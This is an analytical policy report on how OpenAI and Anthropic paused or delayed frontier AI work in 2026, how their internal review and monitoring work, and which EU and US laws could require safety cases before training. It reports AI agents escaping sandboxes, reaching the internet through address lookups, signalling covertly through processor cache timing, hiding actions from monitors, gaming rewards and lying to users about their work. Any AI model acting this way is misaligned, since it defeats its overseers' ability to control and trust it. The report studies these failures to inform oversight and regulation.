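**Independence.** OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to object only in the worst cases. The Foundation's directors don't depend on the company's executives for their seats, but the Foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so an expensive delay also reduces its wealth. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, relaying a report by Axios, says that some employees feared company leaders would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

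Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings is useful only if somebody there raises the problem, and Toner sat through a meeting where nobody did. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to read the logs and question staff without asking the project team first. Insiders can do this more easily than the outside assessors OpenAI brought in. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of those assessors can read the company's internal messages.

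**Review systems differ in what happens if the reviewer doesn't act.** At Google DeepMind, a model that needs a safety case can't go on general release until a council approves it. Similarly, in Control Room, a job without an approved safety case gets no output from the model. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has to act to halt a release, so the release goes ahead if the committee is busy or badly informed. Anthropic's Trust has no say in releases.

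**Overruling safety objections.** NASA's administrator could overrule two objectors and launch the shuttle on schedule. Suppose Larkspur's chief executive has the same power, but must answer each of the head of safety's findings in writing and can't start the run until the board has read the findings and his answers and met. Overruling her would delay the run by several days and leave a signed record that a court could read later. He would probably do it only if he thought she was clearly wrong. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the company doesn't publish how often they do.

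A reviewer who stops a run can delay it only overnight if the project lead can restart it the next morning. Right after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models from producing output for research jobs that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide which could resume, and a significant number were still on hold in mid-August. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. That is the right rule, provided that the people who judge whether a job meets the requirements aren't the ones waiting to run it.

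### A stop that needs no executive

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August avoids many of these problems, because nobody has to go to the chief executive. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity themselves unless they can show in time that the alert is false. Disagreement among the teams should also lead to a pause, because they haven't shown that the alert is false.

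Because the alert itself may take 30 minutes to arrive, a model could continue for about an hour. OpenAI also doesn't say in its August post who may restart the activity after such a pause.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if the team had spent half an hour debating the alert, it would have had plenty of time to stop them. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what the agents had done, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

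Pausing on suspicion also costs money. Larkspur's cluster costs $250,000 an hour. If four false alarms a week each stop its RL run for two hours, it loses $2 million a week, or $12 million over six weeks. That is less than 5% of the cluster's rent over those weeks, which seems a reasonable price. However, engineers who have seen twenty false alarms in a row may start to clear alerts too quickly, so Larkspur should keep checking samples of the ones they dismissed.

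An incident tested the rule within weeks, with mixed results. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the internet address lookup system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 日本時事新聞.

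If this alert was in the highest category, where a sandbox breach presumably belongs, staff should have paused the run within 45 minutes of the first query. They were at least an hour and three-quarters late. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as wanting to see what the agent did next. But under the rule, they are only "expected" to pause, and people can easily miss an expectation while they are still working out what has happened.

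Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but a person or an automated system still has to give that instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

OpenAI no longer relies on a person to decide whether to stop training in the kind of case that went wrong in September. If the monitoring system detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it now stops the job and pages the security team. Software can recognise such a breach fairly reliably. It would be much harder to write a program that decides whether a model is aligned well enough to continue training, so that decision still depends on the people whose independence is in doubt.

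## What happened when developers stopped in 2026

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their most capable models at least six times in 2026. The developer made each decision itself, without an order from a court or regulator.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for going ahead | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL for release (summer) | Hugging Face breach | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Research jobs that met new controls | Two weeks | Stronger sandboxes, wider monitoring | None announced |
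| OpenAI, largest planned RL run (summer) | The breach, and signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | One run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | None announced |
| Anthropic, higher-risk RL environments (summer) | Claude models reached real systems during evaluations | Those environments, and some cyber evaluations | Other RL training | Several weeks, longer for some | A live monitor for escape attempts; manual review for some | METR review of the incidents planned |
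| OpenAI, most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use | Work on less capable models | 6 or 11 days, depending on the starting point | Gap closed, more attacks on the sandbox | None announced for the restart |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor alignment test results | Public release | Plans for more RL on the same base model | Permanent for this version | None, since OpenAI dropped the release | None announced |
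| Anthropic, next model (November) | No incident | Start of pretraining | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress | None announced |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

These stops resemble a smaller one that OpenAI reported on 20 July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and replayed a small set of the old cases. The monitoring now caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. Someone outside the company might have judged one of these more harshly, since the model logged into other machines under its user's name and tried, unsuccessfully,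 to get into other employees' machines.

The Hugging Face breach led to much larger stops. OpenAI halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. In August it also paused parts of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a frontier developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

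OpenAI had already spent heavily by then. It built Astra on its largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the hourly rate of $2.50 per processor assumed for Larkspur, leaving 100,000 processors idle for two weeks would cost $84 million. OpenAI probably lost much less, because it could use the processors for other work and it kept what it had already trained. So a developer will accept a delay after spending a great deal, but accepting a delay is easier than writing off the spending.

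OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, about six weeks after the breach, and released Astra on 3 September. Ten days before the restart, it had said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. *Path to Astra* (2026), in which OpenAI announced the restart, said only that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

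The same post contains alignment results for Astra, but the run on hold was meant to train later versions. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But within a month GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than Astra on alignment tests, so good results for one model are weak evidence about the next.

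Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delay for a fixed period. That seems a better principle, but outsiders can apply it only if they know the standard. Axios doubted that market pressure would allow either company the time it needed. It also listed several safety leaders who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, so some of the people judging the restart may have been new to the job.

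### Anthropic's quieter pauses

Anthropic said less about its own stops at the time. In mid-August it argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. (An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring a model trains with.) Both statements can be true, because the company had paused some of its training environments and not all work on its models, but anyone who heard only the first would have thought that nothing had stopped.

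The pause followed incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had relied largely on each test environment being configured correctly. When an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, there were few other safeguards to stop the models.

Before it resumed most RL, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags attempts to escape, and adjusted it so that training would not reward models for evading it. Some environments stayed closed until a person could review them, and others until a better classifier was ready. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, considers the RL pause more important than the one in evaluations, and plausibly much more expensive. Reopening environments one at a time is a sensible way to stop only the dangerous part of training, but outsiders can't easily distinguish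 it from ordinary maintenance.

Anthropic had stopped work twice earlier in the year, before it knew of these incidents. In February, during an RL run for its Mythos Preview model, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

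In April the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Staff had been building environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each of these returned to training only after it had been fixed and had passed a new review. This is probably the closest any developer came in 2026 to a pre-run requirement that worked, because the check came before further training and a substantial share of the environments failed it.

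Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. An experiment suggests that training on such environments can make a model more harmful. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Neither the model before that training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. Another AI model simulated all the tools, so the experiment may not predict exactly what would happen on a real network.

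### The September pause

The agent that got out of OpenAI's sandbox on 20 September was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, when its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent guessed which benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in a stored copy of it. It then tested its network access and found that the system for looking up internet addresses could reach outside the sandbox. It used that system to ask a public chatbot for the capital of France and, after getting the right answer, sent 18 more questions.

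OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI stopped the run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It also gave up on training the affected model, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. This is the clearest public example of a developer treating a failed safety case as a reason to stop.

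Business Standard reports that the run should have halted automatically and that, when it didn't, staff were confused about whether to stop it. That confusion helps explain why they took two and a half hours to do so.

The wider pause became public on Friday 25 September. OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing other incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

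The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in its headline start with the incident, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. The wider pause lasted six days, counted from the announcement.

OpenAI had set two conditions for restarting: it would confirm that it had closed the gap, and it would carry out more attacks on its own systems. The second condition did not require the sandbox to withstand those attacks. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company had left some services connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also discovered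 how to signal to each other by changing the data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted. Under Larkspur's rule, one escape would block the run until the team had closed the route and repeated all the attacks. OpenAI now attacks its sandboxes continuously, which may achieve something similar, but its published conditions didn't require it. In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it, which doesn't rule out a difficult one.

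Since the restart, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, which goes further than fixing one gap. The company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI hasn't specified what those safeguards would be.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities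 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They had found serious flaws in the kind of monitoring that OpenAI's safety case relied on, but OpenAI didn't need their agreement to resume training.

### A release cancelled after testing

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model less than a month old. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi that the new model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model was separate from those affected by the September pause.

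The cancellation is better evidence for internal review than the pauses that followed a breach, because OpenAI decided against release on the basis of testing alone. It also lost fairly little by cancelling. It still had Astra to sell and hopes to do further RL on the same base model, so it gave up the release but not the most expensive part of the work. On CNBC, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

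He may well be right, which limits how far we can generalise from this case. A model that lies about its work is a poor product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back. It would face a harder choice with a model that served customers extremely well but had failed a test for something they would never notice.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November differs from the other stops because it came before pretraining and followed no particular incident. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment and "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and Amodei did not leave that judgement to anyone outside the company.

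How much a six-week delay matters depends partly on how fast the company is moving. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would set Anthropic back as much as twelve weeks would have a year before. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress, because it delayed only pretraining and can keep improving its existing models with RL.

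The delay may also have been convenient. Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much compute it needed, and it expects the last of its capacity from SpaceXAI in December. Waiting until January would let it use more of its processors for customers in the meantime, which would make the delay cheaper. There is no evidence that this affected the date.

Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law. Two weeks seems short for studying a new model before it helps build the next one. The company needed several weeks to repair its RL environments in the summer, and one tester said it took two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. Still, if Anthropic publishes the results, the trial could show how much a wait slows research and whether staff keep to it when rushed.

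### Why the share price says little

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. Based on the valuation at the flotation, the increase was worth about $260 billion, whereas a six-week delay might have cost Anthropic at most around $14 billion in revenue over the following year. A six-week change in one model's schedule can hardly explain a movement that large in either direction, so the rise is doubtful evidence that investors reward caution.

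The shares may have risen for other reasons. The company had been listed for only eleven days and had sold about 5% of its stock in the offering, so a small amount of buying could move the price a long way. The shares had jumped 38% in their debut and then lost most of that gain, closing at $91.88 on the last trading day before the announcement, so some investors may have thought they had become cheap. Others may have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation, which critics say would protect established companies. The Associated Press story that WPXI carried reports the rise without giving a cause.

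The price shows that investors didn't rush to sell on news of a six-week delay. That counts against the idea that they punish every delay, but they could react very differently to a six-month halt.

### Publicity, lobbying and half-measures

A pause can be good publicity, because customers can take a warning that a model might be too dangerous to train as a sign that it is powerful. Forkast reports that Altman told Time in an interview on 18 August, the day OpenAI announced its two-week pause, that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Sixteen days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing on Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

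Disclosing these stops may have helped the companies' reputations, but the safety work was real. Companies seeking publicity would hardly have kept some of their stops quiet. Anthropic waited about six months to disclose its February rollback, and told the public about its summer pauses only after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI's accounts of its pauses also include embarrassing details, such as the automatic stop that failed.

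Another suspicion is that the companies use their pauses to lobby for rules that suit them. *Pacing our model development*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, called for changes to California's Senate Bill 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the requirement would help it by making rivals pay too. It would also prevent OpenAI from quietly dropping the monitoring later. A company that sincerely thought monitoring was necessary would ask for the same law, so it is hard to infer OpenAI's motives from the request.

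The criticism that the stops were too limited is better supported. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* observes that the campaign group PauseAI wants a far broader and longer pause than either company made. Both companies stopped the parts of their work that they couldn't trust and carried on with much of the rest. Whether that was enough depends on whether they identified the right parts. The September escape happened less than a month after OpenAI decided that its new requirements were sufficient to restart its largest run.

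Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, objects to this approach because he thinks OpenAI starts by assuming that its RL must continue and then tries to minimize incidents. In his view, other businesses would expect OpenAI to guarantee first that it won't interfere with their systems, and any difficulty in doing so is the laboratory's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if the developer could afford to pay for it and did, but not if the damage might be catastrophic. OpenAI has moved some way towards Heelan's position by training without live internet access, though it can't guarantee that the restriction will hold.

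Both companies reply that they have made sacrifices. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to go ahead safely. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice.

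Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find this out. The promise would be easier to rely on if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would change its mind and let someone else judge whether it had appeared. In the same essay, Amodei writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

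## What the law requires and who can order a stop

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get a safety analysis accepted before they start training a frontier model. Most existing duties begin at release. European law requires developers to notify the regulator somewhat earlier, and several American proposals would go further.

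### Europe: a notice before the model exists

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company puts on the European market. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute long in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before pretraining starts.

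Larkspur's six-week run would be well over the line. If each of its 100,000 accelerators can do 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.63 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Larkspur would know this around the time it signed the lease. If it planned to sell the model in Europe, the Commission should therefore hear about the run before 1 March. But the notice gives the Commission a compute figure, not a safety case it could reject.

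The Act also requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The developer chooses points during development, based on time or compute for example, at which it will run lighter tests. It promises to continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must give the Commission a full report on the model around the time of release.

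So the European code includes an analysis that a model can fail, and that analysis covers training. But the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether the model is below it. The Commission's AI Office reads the framework but doesn't have to approve it. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could enforce the promise about development against a training run whose model hasn't been released.

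Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or send independent experts to do so, and ask for stronger safeguards. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The Act does not list stopping a training run among the Commission's powers.

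### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text on Counsel Stack defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers harm from developing, storing or releasing a model.

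SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework covers the whole company, so a new training run doesn't require a new framework. A report on a particular model is due only at release. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California's attorney general can sue over a breach, but the law doesn't require official approval of a model or give any official the power to block one.

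New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents (72 hours, against California's usual 15 days) and set up an office to oversee the law.

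Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws and argues that transparency is no longer enough.

Two other Californian bills, both from 2025, deal with the reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so companies could train and release models without it. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill requires safety analysis before a training run, though better auditors would be useful for any such requirement.

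### SB 1047 started before training

California came close to having such a rule in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before initial training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut everything down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it, and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.

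A second set of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have gone ahead if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

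Even this bill did not require anyone outside the company to approve the protocol before training. Larkspur could have written its protocol in February, sent a copy to the attorney general and started on time. A bad protocol would have been grounds to sue Larkspur, but the run would have gone ahead unless a judge stopped it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

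Newsom objected mostly to what triggered the duties, and none of his reasons concerned when they applied. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and dropped the duties that applied before training.

### A federal power to stop training

The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to giving an American official power over training. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte's office announced the bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

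The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter requirements for bigger companies. According to BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish a risk framework, undergo an annual audit and publish a report before deploying each new model. The very largest would also face continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations". *The FRONTIER Act*, the bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, applies these assessments to the company's framework, governance and risk monitoring as a whole. It does not require anyone to assess a planned training run before it starts.

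The bill's emergency power does cover training. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. PolicyRisk reports that a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals, and that the courts would have to hear enforcement cases quickly.

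This would solve the speed problem that made ordinary lawsuits useless against a short run. A 45-day order would slightly outlast Larkspur's six-week run. But the Secretary has to learn about the danger first, probably from an incident report, an auditor or a whistleblower, because Larkspur doesn't have to submit anything when it starts. "Imminent catastrophic risk" is also a demanding standard. The Hugging Face breach came nowhere near 50 deaths. Like the Challenger engineers, an official who wanted to halt OpenAI's training the next day would have had the burden of proving that something much worse was about to happen.

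The bill will expire with the current Congress in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. His executive order makes the review of frontier models voluntary, and a clause quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* rules out reading the order as creating mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

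Other bills would ban AI development or deployment until certain conditions are met. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until a list of federal safeguards is in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. A 2025 Senate bill (text on Congress.wiki) would prohibit deployment by any developer that had not cooperated with a federal evaluation programme. Like most of the state laws, it does not restrict the start of training.

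A federal law could also remove duties that states have imposed. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That clause could have blocked a state from requiring developers to have their safety cases audited before a run. In November, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but she hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The technology industry wants one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects to a provision that would override state law for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

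### The regimes compared

| Regime | When duties begin | What the developer produces | Who reviews it | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | When the developer knows a run will pass 10^25 FLOP | Notice, safety framework, then a report on the model | The Commission's AI Office, without prior approval | The Commission, for models on the market |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Company framework once covered; model report at release | Framework, model report, summaries on internal use | No prior review | Nobody |
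| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Framework, model report, incident reports | A new state office, without prior approval | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed in 2026) | No pre-run duty in Amodei's account | Safety framework, incident reports | Mainly the public, through disclosure | No such power in Amodei's account |
| California SB 813 (bill of 2025) | When a developer applies | Application for a certificate | Private bodies licensed by the state | Nobody |
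| California AB 1405 (bill of 2025) | When an auditor registers | Nothing, since the duties are the auditors' | The state keeps the register | Nobody |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Before initial training | Safety protocol, means of shutdown | Yearly outside auditors | A court, if the attorney general sued |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Model report before release | Reports, framework | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, including during training, in an emergency |

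Only SB 1047 would have required a written safety plan before a training run could start, and it never became law. Among the laws in force, the EU's comes closest. It requires a notice, but the notice doesn't need a response.

### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic proposed a stronger law in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with measures of capability.

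Larkspur's training run uses more than ten times the threshold amount of compute, but the money tests would exempt the company from the framework if it earned $400 million last year and spends $900 million on research. Anthropic argues that the thresholds put the obligations where models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but revenue is a poor guide to that capability because a new company has little revenue until after it has trained the model.

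Covered developers would publish a safety framework and issue a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law taking effect, each would hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers. That would be better than letting developers choose, but a developer could still start and finish a six-week training run between reports.

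In the June proposal, the government's power applied to release. Amodei based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration and wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. He expected that stricter rules might be necessary later, perhaps soon, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

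### What Amodei added in November

Five months later, after the summer's escapes, he extended the proposal to training. Diario TI gives a full account of the five principles in his essay of 30 November:

1. Developers assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
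3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
4. A much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Together, these cover most of what an enforceable pre-run requirement needs. The start of training is a clear trigger, the regulator has a veto, and embedded evaluators make it harder to hide a breach. The outline is much vaguer about what would count as failing, because Amodei would leave the capability thresholds to a qualified agency and suggests no values. The first principle also doesn't say whether a developer has to wait for an answer after filing its assessment. If Larkspur can file on 28 February and start training on 1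 March, a regulator that takes two months to read the assessment won't finish until after the run has ended.

thezvi supports mandatory assessments but asks who would audit them and decide whether they are good enough, and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. A default of "no" would help, because a developer would gain nothing from a vague report if the run stayed on hold until it filed a better one.

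The waiting period is the most precise of the five principles. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, each model could help with capability research for only the last 30 days before its successor was finished. The developer could still use older models during the wait, so research would slow down but not stop.

A developer could avoid the wait in at least two ways. Because the wait applies only after a large jump in ability, the developer might train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none qualifies. It might also label its work as safety research. Repairing flawed RL environments, for example, makes a model less likely to cheat but probably also makes it better at real tasks. An embedded evaluator could check how staff actually used the model, which is one reason the third principle matters to the fourth.

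### Can the regulator be trusted with this?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. That's a little unfair, since in June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he didn't say what form it should take. The FRONTIER Act includes some protections, such as a written finding and an order that expires. But its emergency power still belongs to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, which is a serious weakness if the president has friends or enemies among the developers.

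Even an honest regulator may lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. Amodei cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that this is often the case in the June essay, and adds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he thought this justified asking only for transparency. He no longer thinks so, because he believes Claude Mythos Preview showed conclusively that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity.

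That argument works better for some risks than for others. An evaluator can watch a model break into a test network, then base a standard on what she sees. Nobody has an equally good test for whether people would lose control of a model, especially one that doesn't exist yet. Before a run, a regulator could still usefully check the parts that engineers already understand, such as whether the sandbox has an open route to the internet. It would have a much weaker case for blocking the run because of a forecast about the model's character.

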